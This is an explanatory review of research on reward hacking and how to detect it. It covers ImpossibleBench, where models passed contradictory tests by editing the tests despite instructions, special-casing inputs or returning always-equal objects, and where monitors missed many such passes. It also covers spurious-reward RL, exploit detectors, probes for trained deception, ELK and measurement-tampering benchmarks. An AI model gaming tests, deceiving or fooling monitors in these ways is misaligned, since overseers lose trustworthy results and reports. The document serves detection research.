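*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding problems whose unit tests contradict the written specification. The problems come from LiveCodeBench, which contains short, self-contained programming tasks, and SWE-bench, which contains repairs to real software projects with many files. A language model altered the original tests to create the contradictions. If a correct function returns 4 for an input of 2, the "one-off" version of the task requires 5 instead, and the "conflicting" version requires both 4 and 5. The instructions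 tell the model being tested to follow the specification, so a model that passes has followed the flawed tests, and a perfect score is 0%.

The benchmark has 103 short programming tasks and 349 repair tasks, each in both versions. For the repair tasks, the researchers ran every altered test against the known correct repair and against no repair, and discarded the test if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't check the short programming tasks this way because those tasks had no standard solutions.

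GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off short programs. The more capable models generally passed more of the impossible repair tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The models used four methods to pass the tests. Some edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Some recognised the exact test input and returned the required value. Others counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer on the second call, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, at least on the conflicting repair tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four.

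The rates depended heavily on the circumstances, as these results from the conflicting tasks show.

| Model and tasks | Change in the set-up | Impossible tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, short programs | Loosest to strictest instructions | 92% → 1% |
| o3, short programs | Loosest to strictest instructions | Over 85% → 33% |
| GPT-5, repairs | Looser to strict instructions | 66% → 54% |
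| Claude Opus 4.1, repairs | Looser to strict instructions | 55% → 50% |
| GPT-5, repairs | Added option to stop and ask for a human | 54% → 9% |
| o3, repairs | Added option to stop and ask for a human | 49% → 12% |

The loosest instructions told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which is impossible, so a pass under those instructions may only show which instruction the model prioritized. The strictest instructions told it to stop if the tests were wrong. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting repair tasks under similarly strict wording, which is much better evidence that it prioritized the tests over the specification. But when the researchers gave it an explicit way to stop, it usually stopped. We would not expect the pass rate to drop so much if the model had a fixed drive to pass tests regardless of the circumstances.

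The benchmark therefore measures which signal a model follows in a given situation, but doesn't show what training taught it. Finding that out would require training similar models with and without flawed tests and comparing their rates on the benchmark. The score also counts only successful attempts to game the tests, so a model that tries and fails gets the same score as one that follows the specification.

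It can also be hard to tell why a model passed a test. In one repair task, the specification required replacing a deprecated database setting with one that had a new name, but the altered test required the old one. Claude Opus 4.1 passed the test and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A second model, asked to look for cheating in the transcript, accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86–89% of the passing attempts on short programs but only 42–65% on repair tasks.

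Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate to nearly zero but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks, so the models had also been getting real information about the task from the tests. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

### Better scores from random rewards

A conflict test can detect a policy that follows a flawed reward. But improvement under a reward doesn't prove that a policy learned what the reward measures.

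In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a fixed rule scores each answer. The rule normally gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers replaced it with progressively worse rules and tested the trained models on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The table gives the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics.

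| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 for the correct answer | 29.1 |
| 1 for the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| 1 for matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| 1 at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| 1 for putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random reward carried no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. How often it was given made little difference to the final result, except that nothing changed when it was never given. Among other model families, OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and spurious rewards generally left Llama models no better or made them worse.

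The first explanation, given in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, is that much of the improvement came from the model using an existing skill more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers.

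More frequent use of code can explain at most part of the gain. The figures imply a starting accuracy of 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%. If every answer had used code and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have risen 11.5 points to 60.9%. Training with the random reward raised it by nearly twice that, so answers with code, answers without it, or both must also have become more accurate.

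It may seem odd that a random reward can strengthen any habit. The revised version of the paper, from February 2026, traces the effect to the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a question and makes the above-average ones more likely. Let r be the new probability of a token (a word or part of a word) divided by its old probability, and let A be the amount by which its answer beat the group average. GRPO maximises

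min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where clip keeps r within the stated limits so that no single update is too large. With random rewards, A is positive as often as it is negative, so without clipping the upward and downward pushes would cancel on average. Clipping cuts off the upward pushes once r rises above 1 + ε and the downward pushes once r falls below 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12 and the lower limit at 0.08, so the two cut-offs roughly balance. A token with an old probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can't reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore never blocks updates that raise this token's probability, but it blocks updates that would lower it further once it falls below 0.72. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely. Shao and colleagues conclude that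 this bias can amplify behaviour the model acquired before reinforcement learning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training under random rewards as mainly changing entropy (how evenly the model spreads its choices) rather than using informative rewards.

A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. The table compares their results with the gains Shao and colleagues found with spurious rewards. AIME is a mathematics competition with new problems each year.

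| Problem set | Endings reproduced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Endings reproduced by Llama3.1-8B | Qwen's gain from random rewards (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 21.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | Between −0.4 and 4.5 (range for all rewards other than the correct one) |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. The gain shrinks as the signs of memorisation disappear, but three problem sets that also differ in difficulty aren't enough to establish the cause.

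To test this directly, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen couldn't have seen and repeated the training on them. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. They conclude that contamination of the training data explains the earlier gains. The experiment rules out the idea that a model with strong mathematical skills improves under any reward. It is weaker evidence against the code explanation, because writing code that never runs may not help much with long decimal calculations.

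*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation as the explanation and looks for its mechanism inside the network. But it labels questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had merely begun to reason in code would also get right some questions it had previously got wrong, so this labelling assumes part of what is in dispute.

The starting score may also have been too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions came in the official chat format, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it back to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to several claimed improvements, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

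Each of these explanations may account for part of the gain. Under all of them, the independent reward went up even though the policy had learned nothing from the content of the proxy. A content-free reward is therefore a useful control. If the effects add, only 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500 came from rewarding correct answers. Someone who had trained only with correct rewards would have credited them with all 29.1 points.

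### Telling apart answers with the same reward

The tests so far evaluate a policy as a whole. It would be more useful to know which of its answers earn their reward by being good and which exploit errors in the reward model. The reward can't distinguish them, because a successful exploit scores as highly as a good answer. Beigi and colleagues therefore examined the reward model's activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes when scoring an answer. They used the layer just before the score, which has 4,096 activations for each answer.

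The method trains two networks using a fixed reward model. The "Hacker" is a language model that learns to write answers that get high rewards while avoiding detection. The "Auditor" is a small classifier that uses the reward model's activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. Its examples of genuine answers are ones that people preferred in the original training data.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the researchers needed a way to choose examples of exploitation. For each prompt they took the direction in activation space from the answer people rejected to the one they preferred. Let C be the cosine of the angle between this direction and the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer. Let G be the amount by which the Hacker's reward exceeds that of the preferred answer, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and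 rejected ones. The suspicion score is

S = (1 − C)·G.

Suppose the rejected, preferred and Hacker's answers have rewards of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85, so G = 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. If the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in nearly the same way as the preferred answer does (C = 0.9), its suspicion score is only 0.05. If it differs in another way (C = 0.2), the score is 0.4.

The researchers then compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85.

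| Measure | Mean for genuine answers | Mean for exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4's judgement from the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor's estimate from the activations | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The activations thus contain information that the reward discards. But C had helped to choose the Auditor's examples, so the Auditor might have learned only to measure C. To check, the researchers built a test set in which genuine answers had a low C and exploits had a high C. A detector that used only the preference direction fell below chance on this set. The Auditor's AUC (the probability that it rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit) fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

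This control does not rule out another shortcut. The genuine answers came from a preference dataset and the exploits from the Hacker, so the Auditor could have learned partly to recognise an answer's source. A stricter test would compare genuine and exploitative answers by the same model. The paper's plot of high-reward answers also provides little evidence for the coding task, because it shows 303 exploits and only 2 genuine answers there.

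A more informative experiment used the Auditor's estimate in training. Beigi and colleagues trained new policies with each answer's reward multiplied by a power of the estimated probability that it was genuine, so suspected exploits received almost no reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, sycophantic answers fell from 67.6% under ordinary training to 36.4%, while helpfulness hardly changed, from 79.2 to 78.6. Test gaming fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, and the share of solutions that passed hidden tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. This is close to a replacement test for a reward model. The new policies had most of the same ability without the reward for exploits, so that ability hadn't depended on exploits.

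The Auditor works less well on exploits it wasn't trained on. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on sycophancy and tested it on length, or the reverse, its AUC was 0.75–0.77. Transfer to or from the coding task gave only 0.55–0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The Auditor also needs access to the reward model's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

### Reward errors that help

It would be natural to assume that any error in a reward makes the trained policy worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this is false for a simple kind of policy. Their policy chooses among a fixed set of answers to one question. Each answer has a number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. When the answers share no features, training changes each logit at the rate

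probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward).

Suppose the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 30% of the time, and one of many bad answers the other 69% of the time. The real rewards for these are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is 0.01 + 0.24 − 0.69 = −0.44. The best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre answer's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer initially becomes rarer. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and may take a very long time to leave it.

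If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. The mediocre answer's logit then shrinks and only the best answer's logit grows, so the policy reaches the best answer sooner than it would with the correct reward.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay under the correct reward can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If the best answer has starting probability p, they prove that the time is at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the correct reward and at most on the order of 1/p with the wrong one. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly as p shrinks and, ignoring constants, is only about three when p is one in a million, although the real delay may be longer.

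They sort reward errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the reward | Effect on the real goal |
| --- | --- |
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad answer that is likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the initial average reward | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
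| A very unlikely answer gets a wrong score | Usually harmless |
| A mediocre answer that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Can be helpful |

The fourth row requires care because exploits are often rare at the start. The proof guarantees harmlessness only for a limited training time, and the highest starting probability it allows for the exploit shrinks exponentially as that time grows. With features of unit length, a reward error of 2 and a permitted change of 1% in the policy, that probability must be below about 5 in 10 million for one unit of training time and below about 2 in 100 billion for two. A rare exploit may therefore still take over in a long training run.

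The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting rules. One reward gave half a point for each rule the answer satisfied, and the other gave one point only if it satisfied both. When one rule was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that rule, while the stricter reward let it learn both. This pattern had exceptions, in which partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

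The usual way to evaluate a reward model is to count how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one. In one study, researchers changed this measure to ignore mistakes in which the worse answers still score below the policy's average reward. They then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the real improvement better than the old one, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The researchers measured the real improvement with a separate reward model, whose own errors may have affected the comparison.

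These results make it harder to detect exploitation by retraining. If an engineer corrects an error in a reward, trains a new policy for the same number of steps, and finds that it does worse, the error may only have kept the earlier training away from a mediocre policy, without the old policy exploiting anything. Measuring the old policy with an independent reward would show whether its behaviour was good.

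### Errors of a simulator

A simulator affects the training score because it determines what happens after each action. Suppose a simulated warehouse robot that hits a wall at an angle slides along it instead of stopping. Training may teach it to steer into walls and let them guide it around corners, which would leave a real robot stuck. Zhong and colleagues describe a case from a 1998 paper in which an evolutionary algorithm had to land a simulated aircraft. It found that an extremely large force overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and counted as zero, which gave it a perfect score. A policy can also exploit errors in a simulator that is itself a learned network, often called a world model.

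The divergence test applies here too, with real-world performance as the independent reward. If further training raises the simulated score while real performance falls, the policy is learning the simulator's errors. Testing several policies helps show whether the simulator overrates them all equally, in which case its scores are still useful for choosing among them, or overrates only those that slide along walls, in which case relying on its scores will lead to choosing the wrong policy.

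Unlike the aircraft's overflow, most simulator errors are small inaccuracies in quantities such as friction or braking strength. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, derive how much a trained policy would change if one of these quantities changed. Let θ be the simulator's parameters and φ the policy's. When training has converged, the gradient g(φ, θ) of the simulated score with respect to φ is zero. If θ changes slightly, φ has to change just enough to keep g at zero, which gives

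dφ/dθ = −(∂g/∂φ)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂θ.

The robot that trained with weak simulated brakes makes a simple example. Let θ be the simulated braking strength as a share of the real strength, and φ the distance from an obstacle at which the robot learns to brake. A robot with real brakes needs 10 m, so in the simulator it needs 10/θ. If training penalises the squared difference between φ and 10/θ, then g = −2(φ − 10/θ) and the formula gives

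dφ/dθ = −10/θ².

At θ = 0.8 the robot brakes at 12.5 m and the derivative is −15.6. Making the simulated brakes stronger by one percentage point would therefore shorten the learned distance by about 0.16 m. An engineer can calculate this without retraining the robot and compare many parameters to find those whose errors affect the policy most.

The prediction is reliable only for small changes. Extrapolating from θ = 0.8 to the correct value of 1 gives 12.5 − 0.2 × 15.6 = 9.4 m, but the correct distance is 10 m, so a robot that used the extrapolated distance would hit the obstacle. The derivation also assumes that the policy is at an isolated optimum and that the simulator's behavior varies smoothly with its parameters. Removing the sliding walls would violate these assumptions, because the best policy would take a different route.

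Anand and colleagues use the derivative to adjust the simulator. An inner loop trains a policy in simulation, and an outer loop changes the simulator's parameters to improve that policy's performance in the real world. They aim for the best policy, which doesn't always come from the most accurate simulator. In an earlier paper, *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) stress that in random environments a simulator's predictive accuracy need not correlate with the real-world performance of the policies trained in it.

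Suppose a robot's real stopping distance varies evenly between 9 and 11 m with the condition of the floor. The most accurate single prediction is the average, 10 m. A robot trained in a simulator that always gives 10 m will learn to brake 10 m from an obstacle and will hit it about half the time. A simulator that always gives 11 m makes worse predictions but produces a robot that never hits the obstacle, because the error adds a safety margin that the simulator's reward leaves out. If an engineer corrected this simulator to 10 m and retrained the robot, the new robot would start to crash, even though the old one had not exploited any error.

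The 2026 paper demonstrates the method only on simple simulated examples. The method also needs real-world trials to guide its outer loop, and those same trials would directly show whether a policy exploits the simulator. The derivative adds an estimate of which parameter to correct. If the correction is large, or the policy may have found a qualitatively different strategy, the engineer still has to retrain the policy.

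## What can be read from the policy's internal representations?

Retraining gives only indirect evidence about an existing policy. An engineer with access to the policy's network can instead examine its activations. These may differ even between policies that behave identically, such as the bare-threshold and multiplier robots.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a wall is 10 m away but the depth estimator reads 8 m. An engineer then repairs the estimator, so it reads 10 m for the same wall. The table gives the values the robot's network should hold before and after the repair.

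| Explanation | Before the repair | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network takes the reading at face value and compares it with 10 | 8 | 10 |
| The correction is folded into the weights, and the network compares the reading with 8 | 8 | 10 |
| The network multiplies the reading by 1.25 | 8 and 10 | 10 and 12.5 |
| The network estimates the estimator's error and divides it out | 8, a factor of 1.25, and 10 | 10, a factor of 1, and 10 |
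| The network estimates the true distance from the camera image | 10 | 10 |

The top two rows contain the same values because a correction built into the weights does not appear as a separate variable. To tell these two networks apart, the engineer has to find the threshold and know the distance at which the robot was trained to brake.

### Probes and shared variance

In a real network, no activation comes labelled "distance", so researchers use probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from the activations. A linear probe outputs a weighted sum of them, with weights fitted on examples where the engineer knows the right answer, such as distances measured with a laser. The usual score is

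R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the quantity),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always outputs the average.

The main risk is mistaking the reading for the true state, because the two are correlated. In the earlier estimator, where Y = 0.8W plus 2 m of noise, the best estimate of W is Y + 2, with a mean squared error of 5 m². The variance of W is 25 m², so a probe for W gets an R² of 1 − 5/25 = 0.8 even if the network holds only a copy of Y. An engineer could easily take that score as evidence that the network computes the true distance, when the probe has only learned to add 2 to the reading.

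If the estimator always underestimates W by the same proportion and has no noise, a linear probe for W reaches an R² of 1 on a copy of Y, because the probe can multiply Y by 1.25 itself. A probe for the error does too, since W − Y = 0.25Y. A linear probe therefore can't tell the multiplier robot from the bare-threshold one, and an engineer looking for an estimate of the error has to test the robot with estimators whose errors differ.

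One remedy is to test the probe on cases where the reading conflicts with the wall's actual position. The engineer fits the probe on ordinary runs, freezes it, then adds 3 m to the readings without moving the wall. If the network encodes only the reading, the probe's output rises by 3 m. If the network instead combines the reading with the camera image, weighting them optimally and cutting the error variance from 5 to 2 m², the output rises by only 1.2 m. Beigi and colleagues checked their reward-model detector in a similar way.

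The other remedy is to probe for the part of W that Y can't predict, which here is W − (Y + 2) and has a variance of 5 m². If the network holds only Y, the probe's R² is 0. If the network holds both Y and the better estimate, R² is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. But if it has discarded Y and kept only the combined estimate, a linear probe's R² is just 0.08, because the probe has no copy of Y to subtract. The engineer can avoid this false negative by giving the probe Y as an extra input.

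Even a high score on the remainder may come from computation in the probe rather than in the network. The activations might contain the reading and a raw cue from the image, and the probe might combine them in a way the network never does. Training a similar probe on the raw inputs gives a baseline for how much the probe can compute without the network.

### When two labels agree on every training example

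Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated a complete version of the trap in language models. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either.

The study trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it deceived the rival every time. A truth probe trained on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked almost every pair of positive and negative examples backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain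 the whole gain. The prompt also gives the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input.

Refitting a probe for each condition can also produce a false difference. For one wording of the instructions, a refitted truth probe had an AUC of 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe carried over from another wording had an AUC of 0.986. Both were perfect on ally trials. To test whether repairing an estimator changed a policy's representations, an engineer should therefore use the same frozen probe before and after the repair.

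Probes that are accurate on their training data can also fail on other data without deliberate deception. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual sentences, and from layer 4 on they separated true from false almost perfectly. When the sentences were negated, however, the probes in layers 4–10 ranked false statements above true ones (AUC about 0), though those in the middle layers handled negation well. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on but failed to detect sycophantic lies.

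### What a robot hand remembers

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) is an early example of probing a robot policy for physical quantities. The policy trained in simulation, where the cube's size and mass, gravity and many other properties varied from run to run. It never received these values, but it had a running memory. The researchers recorded this memory and trained small networks to predict from it whether each property was above or below its average.

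At the start of a run, the predictions were close to chance. As the hand handled the cube, accuracy rose above 80% for the cube's size but reached only 50–60% for its mass. The researchers suggest that mass matters less to this policy because the hand turns the cube slowly and deliberately. When they divided the range of sizes into eight equal bins, the probe's uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2.1 in under 5 seconds. They also probed policies trained on the simpler task of turning a block. After 4.8 seconds, accuracy for the block's size was 68% for the policy trained on the least varied simulations and 83% for the one trained on the most varied.

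We would expect this if the policy, like the self-checking robot, estimated an unknown as it went. But a larger cube also holds the fingers farther apart, so the probe might be able to predict the cube's size from a memory of finger positions alone. The researchers compared the probes with random guessing, and that comparison doesn't rule this out. Comparing them with a probe trained on the hand's raw sensor readings would have been a stricter test.

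The researchers also wiped the policy's memory in the middle of simulated runs. Normally, the policy's average time to flip the cube fell by about 1.6 seconds over a run, to about 4 seconds. After a wipe, flips became slower and then sped up again. The memory therefore helps the policy, but a wipe removes everything in it, so the experiment doesn't show that the information about size helps.

*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) combines a probe with a more specific intervention. Its robot policy stores a belief about an object's hidden physics and updates it after each attempt. The researchers trained probes to predict a bar's centre of mass from this belief, using 621 simulated runs of picking up a bar and 630 of pushing one. They took the belief at the successful attempt. A robot that lifts a bar successfully has probably gripped it near the centre of mass, so a memory of the grip could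 have been enough to predict it. For the intervention, the researchers transferred beliefs between objects with the same physics but different shapes. They interpret the results as evidence that the belief encodes the physics rather than the details of one movement.

### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe can find information that has no effect on the policy's actions. For example, a driving network's activations might reveal the colour of every parked car, even if colour never affects its steering.

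*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested whether information that probes could read also controlled behaviour in seven language models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. In models with more than a billion parameters, probes detected fabricated statements better than chance. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found should have made the answers more factual if that direction controlled them, but it didn't in any of the seven models. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) similarly warns that its six ways of reading whether a model recognises a name as real are all passive measurements, which don't show whether the signal drives behaviour.

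A policy may use a piece of information even if pushing its activations along a probe's direction doesn't change its behavior, because the best direction for predicting a quantity can differ from the direction the policy uses. Suppose one activation holds the distance plus some interference and another holds only the interference. A probe predicts the distance best by subtracting the second from the first, even if the policy uses only the first. Pushing along the probe's direction would then change both activations, including the one the policy doesn't use.

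### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run and measures the effect on the output. It could test whether a policy holds an estimate of the error in its inputs. Suppose a self-checking robot drives 0.2 m/s faster for each extra metre of distance, and a probe has found a direction in its activations that seems to hold the correction factor.

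In the donor run, the estimator reads 20% short, the wall is 10 m away and the reading is 8 m. In the receiving run, the estimator is accurate, and both the distance and the reading are 12 m. The engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Let the robot drive long enough in each run to work out its estimator's error, then record the activations h_donor and h_receiving.
2. Write the candidate direction as a vector u of length 1.
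3. Replace only the part of the receiving activations that lies along u: h_new = h_receiving + [u · (h_donor − h_receiving)]u.
4. Let the rest of the network compute an action from h_new.
5. Compare the resulting speed with the speed in the unpatched receiving run.

Each possible meaning of the direction predicts a different change.

| What the direction really holds | Distance the robot acts on after the patch | Change in speed |
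| --- | --- | --- |
| The correction factor, 1.25 | 12 × 1.25 = 15 m | +0.6 m/s |
| The estimate of the true distance | 10 m | −0.4 m/s |
| The copy of the reading | 8 m | −0.8 m/s |
| Nothing the policy uses | 12 m | 0 |

The two runs need different readings. If both readings were 8 m, the robot would act as if the wall were 10 m away whether the engineer patched in the correction factor or the distance estimate, so the engineer couldn't tell the two apart.

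Two controls are useful. Patching from a donor run with an accurate estimator should leave the speed unchanged, since the correction factor is 1 in both runs. Patching by the same amount in a random direction shows how much any disturbance of that size affects the robot.

A patch can also fail even when the explanation is right. If the network keeps two copies of the correction factor and averages them, patching one gives a factor of 1.125, so the speed rises by 0.3 m/s instead of 0.6. If later layers use only the other copy, the speed doesn't change. A robot with memory may recompute the factor from its next few readings, so the effect fades unless the engineer repeats the patch. The factor may also be spread over more directions than the probe found. Patching the whole layer would cover all of them, but it would also replace the reading and the distance.

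Patching can produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal operation, much as correcting some of a bird's concepts can. Erratic behavior after a patch is therefore poor evidence of anything. A change in behavior that had the predicted sign and size, and grew in proportion to the reading, would be hard to explain unless the network used the correction factor. Finding no change would be much weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it.

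### Changing the plans of a game-playing agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent with no explicit model of its game still made plans. The agent had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They first probed the agent's internal representations, then intervened on them.

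For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe had only 160 parameters and used only the activations at the matching position in the network. The probes far outperformed baseline probes that received the raw board, so the agent had already computed much of what it was going to do.

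To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from probes with random weights.

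| Intervention | Layer | Trained probe | Random probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rerouting the agent | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Rerouting the agent | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Rerouting the agent | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Rerouting a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Rerouting a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Rerouting a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded about 30% of the time in five of the six rows, and results varied enormously between random probes. Without this control, the 56.2% in the fourth row would have looked like much stronger evidence than it is. The results for boxes may be weaker partly because all three layers held the plan and the researchers changed only one layer at a time, so the other two could have restored the original route.

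The agent receives the exact board state, so there are no errors in its input to correct. But the experiment shows that the full procedure (probe, raw-input baseline, intervention and random control) can work on a learned policy.

### Newer work on robots

Recent studies apply these tools to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) records a model's activations during a successful run and injects them into runs with other tasks. It counts a feature as a mechanism only if injecting it has the same effect on the robot's behavior. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses patching to find where two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, process changes in the wording of instructions. It also cites a study of five models in which averaging activations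 over input positions destroyed information needed for action, even though the activations could be reconstructed accurately. A summary of the activations can therefore be useless for finding a correction even if it allows accurate reconstruction.

*RoboIRS* (2026) trains a linear classifier on a robot policy's activations, then adds the classifier's weights to those activations to make the policy's actions more like those in successful runs. Even if this helps, it wouldn't show that the policy represents a sensor's error, because runs succeed or fail for many reasons. An engineer could adapt the method by comparing runs that differ only in the sensor's error.

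### Does a model report the world or its sensors?

All of these remedies require someone to know the true state. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addresses the case where nobody does. In its thought experiment, an AI predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planner chooses the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage showed happy people whatever really happened. The predictor may have information about the tampering that never appears on camera, and the open problem is how to train it to report that information. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, considers this problem central to aligning AI with human intentions.

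The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", a network that answers questions using the predictor's activations. People can train it only on questions whose answers they know. A reporter might describe what really happened, or it might describe what a person watching the footage would believe. If people's answers are all correct, both kinds of reporter get every training question right. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training then gives no reason to prefer either one.

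This is the shared-variance trap with a correlation of 1. Here the footage corresponds to the reading and what happened to the true state, and the two agree in every case people can check. Conflict cases would separate the two reporters, but to use them, people would need to know what happened when the footage misled them. Researchers have therefore built artificial versions of the problem in which they know the truth but don't give it to the method they are testing.

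### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four such datasets. In the simplest, a short Python program puts a diamond in a vault, and a protector and a robber then alter the vault. Three measurements check the vault's contents: the greatest shine of any item, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In a "fake positive", all three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. For example, the robber may have left an equally hard rock, while other code forces the remaining two measurements to be positive.

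The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements from the program. A detection method then had to separate real positives from fake ones. It received a trusted set of simple programs, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and an untrusted set, in which they sometimes didn't.

One method, probing after concept erasure, resembles the remedy of probing for what the reading can't predict. In the untrusted set, it finds the direction n from the average activations of examples with at least one negative measurement to the average of those with all positive ones. It removes this direction from every activation vector z by computing

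z − (z · n)n,

with n scaled to length 1, and then trains a probe on the trusted set. The hope is that the probe can no longer use the measurements and so has to use the truth.

Erasure can also remove some of the information the method is meant to find. In the untrusted diamond data, 40% of the training examples were real positives and 10% were fake ones, so the diamond was present in 80% of the examples where all measurements were positive. The erased direction probably also contained much of the information about the diamond. This may explain why the method outperformed two other probing methods only when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

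Another method trains a probe to detect tampering rather than truth. The probe learns to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that someone tampered with only some of them. This method did best on a dataset of stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive an auditor. On the same stories, probes trained simply on the trusted set had AUCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

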